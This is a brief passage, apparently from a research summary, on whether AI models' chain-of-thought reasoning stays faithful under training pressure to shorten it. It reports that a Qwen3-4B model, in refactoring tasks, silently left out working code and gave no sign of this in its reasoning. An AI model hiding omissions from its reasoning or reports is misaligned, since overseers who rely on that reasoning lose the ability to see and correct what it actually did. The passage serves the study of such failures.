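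Tests with planted hints also don't show whether the reasoning would disclose a shortcut that saves effort. In the refactoring tasks, a Qwen3-4B model trained with the same kind of penalty left out working code and gave no sign of it in its reasoning. The models in both faithfulness studies had at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers who found an increase in faithfulness think it could reverse under stronger compression, since faithfulness in their tests peaked at an intermediate length.
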